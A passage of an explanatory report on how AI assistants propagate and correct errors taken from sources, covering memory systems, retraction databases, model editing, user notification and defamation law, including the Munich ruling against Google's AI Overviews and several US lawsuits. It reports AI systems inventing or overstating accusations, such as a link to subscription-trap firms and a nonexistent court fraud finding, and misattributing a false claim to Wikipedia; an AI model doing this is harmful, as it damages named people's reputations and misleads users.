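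That success depended on the system recording the links correctly. When the user mentioned a dependency in a different session from the result it affected, the failure rate rose to between 9.4 and 22.1 per cent. A deep research agent could fail in the same way if it reads a source at one stage, draws a conclusion from it at another and keeps no record connecting the two.

Existing memory products mostly lack these links. According to *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), Mem0 overwrites or deletes an old record when a new one conflicts with it, which destroys the evidence. Zep can mark a single connection as out of date but does not recheck the facts that depended on it. *MEME* (2026) reports that no memory system it tested could reliably reason about dependent facts with its default settings. Most had stored the change and the rule connecting it to other facts, but failed to retrieve or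 use the change.

Deleting the bad record is usually a mistake, because a user may want to know what the assistant said or why it changed its mind. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give records four states: active, in need of verification, useful only as history, and superseded. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the Sydney address becomes superseded but remains available for questions about the past, and the system re-examines restaurant suggestions based on it. When the researchers turned off the step that passes a change on to dependent records, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers supplied the links between records, so the test did not show whether a model could find them.

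A formal retraction is easier to handle than an implied change. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that applies explicit withdrawals directly and uses a model to judge the rest. For example, discussing train travel doesn't make an existing itinerary wrong, but confirming a new destination can make a recommendation wrong. The model may miss some of these connections.

Keeping the source text, and not just a summary, also helps. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), models that could go back to the source recalculated arithmetic answers correctly after only a vague hint that something was wrong. When their memory no longer contained the source, they repeated the wrong value or declined to answer. A model that has the source can also check a false correction against it, although a small model with 8 billion parameters usually gave in to a fabricated source or sustained pressure.

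### How a correction reaches a search index

When a source changes, a search service has to detect the change and update its stored copies. News corrections are hard to track automatically. Newspapers commonly change the online article and add a note explaining what was wrong. The Associated Press tells its staff to label corrections as such, avoiding softer words such as "clarifies", and it can send the correction to the outlets that received the story. But the note does not automatically reach copies that search services and other sites have already stored.

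Scientific publishing has a more systematic approach. In June 2024 the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), an American standards body, approved a set of recommendations on announcing retractions. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) asks publishers to:

- put "RETRACTED:" at the start of the article's title, with a colon so that nobody confuses it with an article about, say, "Retracted Teeth"
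- mark the PDF as retracted and add the date
- link the article and the retraction notice to each other, and make the notice free to read
- send the news in machine-readable form to databases and archives that received the article
- where feasible, inform those responsible for works that rely heavily on the article, such as a meta-analysis that includes its data

The last item resembles a truth maintenance system run by people. Under it, a publisher that retracted a bixonimania paper would try to alert *Cureus*, which would decide what to do about its own article. But the recommendations are voluntary and don't cover ordinary corrections, so a journal that corrects one wrong number in a table has no equivalent checklist.

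NISO treats the complete removal of an article as a rare step, and search companies have good reason to do the same. If an index deleted the *Cureus* article, it would delete the warning too, and a search for bixonimania might return only unlabelled copies of the claim. The index should keep the article and attach a prominent label to every stored passage, because a warning on page one will not reach a model that receives only page six.

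Publishers do not always announce their retractions properly, so an index also needs a central list. The largest is the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref, an organisation that registers identifiers for scholarly works, acquired in September 2023 and made public. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch*, many of the database's retractions did not come from Crossref's member publishers. The database gives the date and reason for each retraction, includes some corrections and reinstatements, and is updated every working day. Crossref also supplies the retractions free through the same automated service as its other data.

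An AI company could therefore compare the identifiers in its index with the list every morning. The research tool Consensus cited far fewer retracted papers after it added this kind of data. Copies without an identifier are harder to match. Gracia matched papers by title and year, and 145 of the 150 matches checked were right. At that rate, about one label in thirty would go to the wrong publication, so a system should confirm such matches before labeling them.

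A public list of retractions helps only if someone checks it. In a random sample of 397 retracted papers, Gracia found that 53 per cent were cited at least once in work published a year or more after the retraction. OpenAlex, the free index he used, correctly labelled 392 of the 397 as retracted. Bakker (2025) estimates in *NISO’s Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* that only about 5 per cent of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction. A search system can check the list every time it cites a paper, whereas human authors may cite from memory or from an old PDF.

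### Can a developer correct the model itself?

A corrected index doesn't change what a model learned in training. Correcting the training data and training a new model takes months and a great deal of computing, and the corrections are often missing from the data. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public dataset for training models on science, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that for 79 per cent of them the dataset contains no mention of the retraction. In a legal dataset, 1,989 of the 2,082 errors he could check were still uncorrected.

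He suggests that dataset builders add a field that points to the correction, so they can replace, remove or label the old text. This would require few resources, but nobody has shown how much it would improve answers. Gracia found that a model trained on uncorrected legal texts was no more likely to favour the errors than the model it was built from.

Model editing is faster. It changes a small number of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to replace one fact. ROME, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats part of one layer as a lookup table. A vector *k* represents the subject, such as NATO, and multiplying it by the weight matrix *W* gives the information that the layer returns. To make the layer return a new vector *v* instead, ROME replaces *W* with

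*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ ÷ (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

Here *C* is a matrix that summarises the subject vectors the layer receives from ordinary text. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, so the edit works for NATO. For another subject, with vector *j*, the layer's output shifts by

(*v* − *Wk*) × (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*j*) ÷ (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

The fraction in this formula explains two side effects. It is close to zero for most unrelated subjects, but it can be larger for a subject whose vector resembles NATO's, such as another alliance, so that subject may pick up part of the change. Facts that should change may also stay the same. If Sweden's vector is very different from NATO's, the edited model could answer that NATO has 32 members and still answer that Sweden is not one of them.

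Researchers call the second problem a failure of ripple effects. The 2025 survey *Memory in Large Language Models* describes a test with about 5,000 edits. Methods that changed a model's weights updated related facts less than half the time, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. Jia-Chen Gu and colleagues (2024) also found that editing can harm a model's general abilities, so a developer who corrected thousands of facts this way would have to retest the whole model.

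For most errors, it is therefore safer to leave the weights unchanged and give the model a labelled correction when the subject comes up. This worked well for the larger models in Gracia's test with EU law. It works only if the system detects that the correction is relevant, and it doesn't help someone who runs the model offline.

### Telling people who already have the answer

None of these repairs reaches a user who read the answer and never came back. There is no public evidence that any major assistant tells past users when an answer turns out to be wrong because of its source. Companies sometimes learn of errors from the people harmed by them, as Google did from publishers in Munich, whose complaint the next section covers, but changing future answers doesn't inform people who read the old one.

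Users currently have to discover such errors themselves. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don’t They?* criticises *Wired* for advising readers to remember that AI platforms are probably "stuck in the past". That advice makes users responsible for anticipating a failure whose causes they can't see. Retractions are even harder to anticipate, because the source may have looked sound when the user asked.

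A company whose assistant has user accounts and saved conversations can often identify exactly who received an answer, whereas a newspaper can't identify all its readers. The company could store the identifiers of the sources with each saved answer and compare them with new retractions. When a source was retracted, a model could reread the affected answers and decide whether the error mattered. If it did, the user would see a notice above the old answer on returning to the conversation. For an urgent error, such as a wrong drug dose, the company could also send a message.

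The privacy objection is serious. A list of everyone who received an answer based on a paper about HIV, for example, would be dangerous if it leaked, and a court or government might demand it. But a company can avoid keeping a central list by storing the source identifiers inside the saved conversation, which already contains the question, and deleting them when the user deletes the conversation. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) recommends collecting as little personal data as possible, limiting how long systems keep it, and letting users correct or delete both memories and the links between them.

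A company that followed these rules could not notify people who use temporary chats or delete their history, but those people have chosen privacy over later contact. A message outside the app should also avoid naming the subject, for example by saying only "We have corrected an answer in your history," since someone else may see the user's phone.

Recording the sources used for each answer would take little storage. If an assistant gave a million answers a day, each with ten sources, and each source identifier took 100 bytes, the records would add one gigabyte a day. Rereading the affected answers would take more work, but a retraction would affect only the answers that used the retracted source. Finding those answers is harder if the assistant also read pages that it did not cite, so the record has to include every page it used.

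The bigger drawback of notices is that they take up the user's attention. If people received one every time a company changed its chief executive, they would soon ignore the ones about drug doses. The assistant should send a notice if its answer was wrong from the start and the user could still act on it, but it usually doesn't need to correct an answer that has merely gone out of date. Someone who read in 2025 that NATO had 30 members can probably wait for the correction until they reopen the conversation. The employer who asked about drivers' records needs a message now, before shredding any that are less than two years old.

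## Who is legally answerable for a false claim taken from a source?

Suppose a blog falsely accuses a builder of fraud, and an AI assistant repeats the accusation to someone about to hire him. The builder can sue the blogger for defamation, the legal wrong of harming someone's reputation with a false statement. Whether he can also sue the company behind the assistant depends on the country, how closely the answer followed the blog, and what the company knew. The best-known rulings on AI systems mostly concern errors the systems made up, so lawyers have to use those rulings and older law about people who repeat libels to work out who is liable for errors taken from a source.

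### The repetition rule

Under English and American common law, anyone who repeats a libel (a defamatory statement in writing or another lasting form) is generally liable as if they had made it first. Naming the source is no defence. The sentence "According to a local blog, the builder is a fraud" may be literally true, because the blog did say so, but a court will ask whether the builder committed fraud. In the English case *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964), Lord Devlin said that a speaker cannot escape liability by putting the libel behind a phrase such as "I have been told that".

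The rule can be justified because a repetition can do far more harm than the original, though it can seem harsh on someone who honestly passed on what they had read. The blog may have fifty readers, while a newspaper would bring the accusation to most of the builder's customers.

One exception is the fair report privilege, which protects a fair and accurate account of official proceedings, such as a trial. A newspaper can report that a witness called the builder a thief, even if the witness lied, because the public needs to know what happens in court. The newspaper loses this protection if it reports the accusation as the court's verdict.

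Some places also protect neutral reporting of accusations that people make outside official proceedings. In the leading American case, *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), *The New York Times* had reported that the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, was accusing several scientists of being paid to lie about the pesticide DDT. The article included denials from the scientists. A federal appeals court threw out a jury's verdict against the newspaper. It held that the press may accurately and neutrally report serious charges made by a responsible, prominent organisation against a public figure, even if the press doubts them. A newspaper that endorses the charges loses the protection. Other American courts are divided on this rule, and Pennsylvania's supreme court rejected it in 2004. England's Defamation Act 2013 has a similar rule for accurate and impartial accounts of a dispute.

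The closest existing legal rule for inherited errors is the wire service defence, which a number of American states recognise. It goes back to the Florida case *Layne v. Tribune Co.* (1933). Under the defence, a newspaper that reprints a story from a reputable news agency is not liable for the agency's mistake if the newspaper had no reason to doubt the story and did not substantially change it. An AI company could ask for the same treatment when its assistant faithfully reports an AP story, but it would have a much weaker case if the source were a Reddit thread.

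### Section 230

In the United States, online services have a broader protection that does not cover printed newspapers. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If a search engine displays the blog's sentence about the builder, he can sue the blogger but not the search company. In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service keeps this immunity even after being told that the content is false.

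The immunity covers only other people's content. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it. In the *Roommates.com* case, a housing website lost its immunity because it had required users to disclose characteristics that landlords may not discriminate on. The appeals court held that a service loses protection when it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful.

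Nobody yet knows exactly where AI answers fall. The wording of the statute and these two cases suggest the following:

| What the user sees | Who made the false claim | Is the company immune? |
|---|---|---|
| A search result that copies the blog's sentence | The blogger | Yes |
| An AI answer that accurately quotes the sentence and names the blog | The blogger | Probably |
| An AI answer that faithfully restates the accusation in its own voice | The blogger made the accusation, and the AI system wrote the new sentence | Unsettled |
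| An AI answer that turns the accusation into a criminal conviction | The AI system, at least in part | Probably not |

Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, argues that Section 230 does not protect AI output. She writes that, as of February 2026, no court had explicitly extended the immunity to it. She draws on *Large Libel Models?*, in which the law professor Eugene Volokh answers the defence that a chatbot only rearranges other people's words. Volokh points out that all human speech rearranges words and patterns the speaker has met before, yet people are liable for the libels they produce.

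That answer is good when a chatbot assembles a new accusation, but less convincing when it accurately quotes an old one, because both the words and the accusation then come from someone else. Baughman, who represents a man suing Google over AI output, argues her position most strongly for false information that did not exist before the chatbot produced it.

In *Bouck*, a court let plaintiffs proceed on the theory that generative AI tools can make a social media platform a "creator" of unlawful content, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). The ruling came at an early stage of the case, made no findings of fact and does not bind other courts.

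### The Munich judgment

The most detailed ruling against an AI company comes from Germany, where Section 230 does not apply. In January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggests that word when people type the shop's name. The AI Overview of 20 January began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publisher to companies that ran subscription traps, which trick people into paid subscriptions. It also listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers on what to do.

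A second search, on 26 January, produced a similar answer, which added the claim that the publisher billed people on the basis of telephone calls that never took place. Both answers cited a law firm's article as their first source. The article warned about a different company and did not mention the publisher.

The publisher and one of its subsidiaries complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. According to the publishers, a search on 10 February still produced a text similar in its main points. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

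On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order is an injunction, not an award of damages. German law allows an injunction against an unlawful statement whether or not the speaker was at fault, so the publishers did not have to show that Google had been careless.

Google had relied on a 2018 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Under that decision, a search engine has to act only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation, because nobody could check every page on the web and the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich court refused to apply this rule to AI Overviews. PPC Land, a marketing news site, sorts its reasons for treating them as Google's own statements into three:

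1. Google's system used its own words and its own structure. None of the linked pages answered "Yes" to the user's question or arranged the accusations under headings such as "What You Can Do".
2. The overviews contained claims that were in none of the linked pages, above all the connection with the subscription-trap companies.
3. If Google were not responsible, the publishers might have nobody to sue. The linked sites had not made the false connection, and under the search engine rule Google would have had to act only on obvious violations.

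The court also found that AI Overviews are not essential, because ordinary links already make the web usable. Google could compare an overview with the pages it was based on without contacting anyone, but did not do so even after the complaint.

At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared users to "front-page readers", a term in German press law for people who see a newspaper's headlines without reading the articles. A publisher can be liable for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article corrects it. The same applies to an AI Overview, which a reader can understand without opening the links. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to verify every link. Pew's finding that users hardly ever click on links in these summaries suggests that the court was realistic about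 how people read them.

The court held Google responsible for the statement about dubious business practices without finding that anyone believed it, which bears on the dispute over whether machines can assert anything. It classed the statement as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is unreasonable. But this opinion rested on the false connection with other companies, and it did not express anyone's conviction because an algorithm had produced it. The court therefore gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than the publishers' reputation.

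Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google announced it would appeal the judgment, which was not yet final when he wrote.

### Would a faithful summary have been lawful?

The Munich judgment does not directly decide what happens when an overview accurately repeats a false source. The central claim in that case was the overview's own error, since no linked page connected the publisher with the other companies. If the law firm's article had falsely accused the publisher and Google had summarised it faithfully, the second reason would disappear, and the third would be much weaker because the publisher could sue the law firm. Only the first reason, that Google's system had written its own text, would still apply in full.

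One part of the judgment suggests this might be enough. The overviews also stated that the publisher demanded money from customers who had already paid, often changed its name and web addresses, failed to unlock digital content and ignored calls and letters. Google argued that such complaints appeared in customer reviews and forums. The court replied that Google had adopted the claims by expressing them in words the reviews did not contain.

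Since these claims damaged the publisher's reputation, Google had to prove they were true, and it could not. The court did not accept reviews by unknown people as proof, and Google had not shown that a person or its AI had checked them. By this reasoning, a company can be liable for restating a complaint that a real customer made. But the court never determined whether the overviews had summarised the reviews accurately, so this case, too, was not a clear test of liability for an error taken from a source.

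Google might have done better with "Some customers complain on review sites that they could not open content they had paid for." That sentence makes a narrower claim, which Google could have supported by producing the reviews. The court did not decide whether that wording would have been lawful.

The burden of proof affected the outcome. The overview of 20 January also claimed that the publisher worked with a debt collection agency. The court did not consider this claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, so the publishers had to disprove it. They failed to do so and lost on that point.

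### What other German courts have decided

Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on liability for AI companies. He places three earlier decisions beside Munich:

| Court | Date | Area of law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt Regional Court | 10 September 2025 | Competition | The court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the claim because this one was not false. |
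| Hamburg Regional Court | 23 September 2025 | Personality rights | The court applied these rights to a chatbot's fabrication. |
| Hamm Higher Regional Court | 12 May 2026 | Unfair competition | The court found a similar duty and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. |

A Berlin decision of 1 June 2026 fits this pattern less well. A perfume company objected that Google's AI answers listed cheap imitations, known in German as "scent twins", of its branded perfumes. LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court, rejected its claims. To infringe an EU trade mark, a company must use the mark in its own commercial communication. The court held that Google had only summarised websites that advertised the imitations, and had not steered the content of the answers or given the impression that they were its own advertising.

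The Berlin and Munich courts were answering different questions, so The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*, whose headline continues with "not original content", goes too far when it describes the Berlin result as the opposite of Munich's. Nobody asked the Berlin court whether Google was responsible for a false statement about a company. Similarly, a newspaper can mention a perfume brand without using the trade mark for its own business, and still be liable if it libels the manufacturer.

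The courts disagree about how much control Google has. The Munich court reasoned that only Google could influence its AI and the algorithms behind it, while the Berlin court found that Google merely provided the technical means for presenting other people's content. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, favors the Berlin view and argues that the Munich approach could make companies remove too much. The Federal Court of Justice may have to choose between these views when it hears the Hamm case.

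### What American courts have decided

Many rulings in American lawsuits over AI output decide only whether a case can continue. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case at the start, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the claim could succeed, so a ruling for the plaintiff at that stage does not mean that the allegations are true.

| Case | What the AI output allegedly claimed | Stage reached |
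|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | A radio host had embezzled money | OpenAI won in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | An activist had committed or been accused of serious crimes | A judge let the case continue in July 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google* | An author was serving a life sentence | A judge let part of the case continue in September 2026 |
| *LTL LED v. Google* | A state attorney general had sued a solar company | A federal court returned the case to a state court in January 2026 |
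| Grybniak's suits against Google and X | A federal court had found that a businessman committed fraud | Filed |

OpenAI won because of unusual facts. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it falsely named the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a review of the cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could not open the document. He also had the real complaint, knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and found out within about 90 minutes that the claim was false. The Georgia court concluded that no reasonable reader in his position would have taken the answer as fact.

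The court also rejected the argument that releasing software that can produce made-up claims is negligent in itself. OpenAI had presented expert evidence of its efforts to reduce such errors, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual harm. A reader who sees a confidently worded answer with a link to a real but mistaken article is in a very different position from that journalist.

The solar company's case is, by the company's account, closer to that situation. Wolf River Electric alleges that the AI Overview appeared beside cited sources that did not support it, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. It is seeking more than $100 million. Quinn Emanuel notes that the overview reached the general public, who had no document at hand to check it against.

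Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly made between August and October 2025, including false accusations of sexual assault and false criminal convictions. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case. Google had pointed to its disclaimers, but the judge could not tell from the complaint what they contained or who had seen them.

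Some of Starbuck's evidence is weak. He relies on a chatbot's output for the claims that the chatbot had given false information about him to 2,843,917 people and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. The judge held only that both claims were possible, which is all that Delaware requires at this stage, and said that Google could challenge them later.

News reports can blur these distinctions. Starbuck is not suing Google over the 2023 statements by Bard, its older chatbot. The judge considered his complaints about them only as possible evidence of what Google knew. But Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, says Google could be liable for Bard's statements, including one that linked Starbuck to a white supremacist.

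James Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired a television series, alleges in a defamation suit that Google described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article did not say so. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint, filed on 14 October, alleges that further false statements appeared as late as 28 September 2026. If his account is right, the attribution made Google's own error look like one copied from Wikipedia, and Wikipedia would have been wrongly blamed for it.

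Google's defence in Illinois resembles the one it used in Munich. In a brief filed in January, the company argued that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, because disclaimers accompany them (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). The judge in Keene's case declined to dismiss the case on this ground because the two sides disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared at all.

### Grybniak and the overstated summary

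The two suits by Sergii Grybniak come closest to involving an error taken from a source, because they concern summaries of real documents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud and of selling unregistered crypto tokens. A court ruled against him on registration but found that the fraud claims needed a trial. He then settled without admitting or denying the allegations and agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty.

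Google's and X's systems allegedly went further and stated that a federal court had found him responsible for fraud or deception. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces an answer from X's chatbot Grok that attributed the finding of fraud to both the SEC and a federal court. According to the post, the attribution to the SEC is apparently true and the attribution to the court is apparently wrong.

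The fair report privilege matters here. "The SEC accused Grybniak of fraud, and he settled without admitting it" would be an accurate account of an official proceeding. In states that extend the privilege to any speaker, an AI company could probably publish that sentence safely even if the SEC had been mistaken. The company loses that protection if it adds a court finding that does not exist. The two versions differ by only a few words, which a system that shortens documents could easily drop.

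An answer can also defame someone even when each part of it matches a source. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, Bing allegedly combined the biographies of an aerospace educator and a convicted terrorist with almost the same name. The details about the conviction were true of the other man. A test that checked each statement separately against the linked pages might have missed the error, unless it also checked which Battle each page was about. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration in October 2024, so the case may never produce a public ruling on this kind of error.

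### Should the original speaker answer alone?

James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) argues that when a model accurately repeats someone's claim, the victim should generally sue the person who made it. The essay would remove Section 230 protection only if five conditions were all met, and it credits much of this test to Volokh's article:

- nobody can reasonably trace the false claim to an existing source
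- the user did not ask for it or supply it
- the company received a detailed notice of the error
- the victim suffered real harm
- the company failed to act within a reasonable time after the notice

The first condition would exclude inherited errors altogether, and there is a good argument for it. An AI company usually cannot tell whether a customer's complaint about a builder is true. If it were liable for every false complaint its assistant summarised, it might stop reporting complaints, and people would lose true warnings about bad builders too. The blogger, by contrast, knows what the accusation is based on and can be asked to prove it.

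But suing the original speaker often achieves little. The blogger may be anonymous, bankrupt or in another country. Even a successful lawsuit might not remove the claim from the assistant's answers, because a search service may still have a stored copy. If a million people saw the accusation in an AI answer and fifty saw it on the blog, the blogger did not cause most of the harm alone.

Sometimes the original speaker has done nothing wrong. Suppose a newspaper accurately reports in 2019 that police have charged a nurse with theft, and a jury acquits her in 2021. In 2026, an assistant finds the old article and tells a hospital that she is facing charges. The story was true when it was published, so she has no good claim against the newspaper. If a court treated the old article as the source of the assistant's claim, the institute's first condition would leave her with nobody to sue. The Munich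 court and Baughman both worry about such a gap for errors that an AI invents, but it can also arise for errors taken from a source.

The case for leaving liability with the speaker is strongest when an assistant accurately quotes a current source and names it, and weakest when the assistant drops the source's name and date and states the claim as fact, because the reader then has no reason to think the claim came from someone else. A legislature could also make the blogger pay for the damage and require the AI company to stop repeating the claim once it had good evidence that the claim was false.

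### Wrong advice that libels nobody

Defamation law does not help most people who receive an inherited error. Copilot's outdated answer about NATO harmed nobody's reputation, and neither would an answer that gave the wrong drug dose. Someone who took that dose would have to sue under another area of law, such as negligence or product liability, where publishers have usually won.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked after consulting an encyclopedia of mushrooms. Putnam had bought copies of the book from a British publisher and sold them in the United States, but had neither written nor edited it. A federal appeals court held that Putnam had no duty to check the contents and was not liable for the error it had passed on.

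The European Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had printed a health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

An AI company could rely on both cases. A patient could reply that a book gives everyone the same text, while an assistant answers one person's question about their own symptoms, which makes it more like an adviser. That argument would be strongest if the company had advertised its assistant as a source of medical help.

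### What a complaint changes

A complaint about a false answer can change a case because it affects what the company knew. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", which means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually has to prove only negligence. An AI company that has never heard of the builder can plausibly say it did not know the claim about him was false, but that is much harder after he has sent it a court record clearing his name.

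Quinn Emanuel objects that courts traditionally judge fault at the moment of publication, so a later complaint cannot show what the publisher knew earlier. This makes sense for a printed newspaper, but an AI system writes a new answer each time someone asks, so an answer it gives after the complaint is a new publication. Starbuck's lawyers allege that Google's legal department received letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first statement in his lawsuit dates from 14 August.

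That order of events may help him, but the letters were not part of the court record when Judge Adams ruled. She held only that the letters could have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for Google's AI. Starbuck will eventually have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that those particular people acted with actual malice. The letters might not be enough if nobody with authority over the product read them.

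For negligence, American courts sometimes use a comparison proposed by Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is required if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the harm. This is close to the rule for deciding when a model should check a claim, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, which also allows for checks that miss the error.

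Suppose that a false accusation of fraud does 1,000 units of harm, that the source is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and that having an employee investigate costs 50 units and would reveal 60 per cent of errors. Before any complaint, investigating would prevent an expected 6 units of harm (0.01 × 0.6 × 1,000), far less than its cost. A complaint with good evidence might raise the probability of an error to 50 per cent and the chance of finding it to 90 per cent. Investigating would then prevent an expected 450 units of harm (0.5 × 0.9 × 1,000). A company that reasonably did not have an employee investigate before the complaint could therefore be negligent if it still did not do so afterwards.

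None of this helps the builder if Section 230 applies, since under *Zeran* a service keeps its immunity after a complaint. The legal consequences could therefore depend on how the assistant repeated the blog post. The company might be free to ignore his complaint if the assistant quoted the post exactly. But if the assistant restated the accusation in its own voice, and a court treated that sentence as the company's own content, ignoring the complaint could be the strongest evidence against the company.

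In Germany, the Munich court did not decide whether an AI company has to review an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had already complained. But it rejected the idea that, after a complaint, the company would have to correct only obvious violations. The Berlin case provides no guidance on these questions, since the perfume company made clear that it was not suing over Google's failure to act after a warning.

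The Munich court expected Google to compare the disputed overview with its sources. That comparison would have exposed the invented connection with the subscription-trap companies, but it would not catch an error copied from a source. A complaint about a copied error should identify the mistaken page and include independent evidence against it, such as a court record or a retraction notice. The company needs to tell its reviewers to check that evidence, and not to close the case as soon as they find a page that supports the answer.

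Deleting every disputed claim would not work either, because a builder who had cheated his customers could then have the warnings removed with one email. While a company investigates, its assistant could attribute the accusation to the blog and add that the builder denies it. Under the repetition rule this would not be a complete defence, but it would do less harm than stating the accusation as fact, and it would keep the warning available in case the blogger was right.
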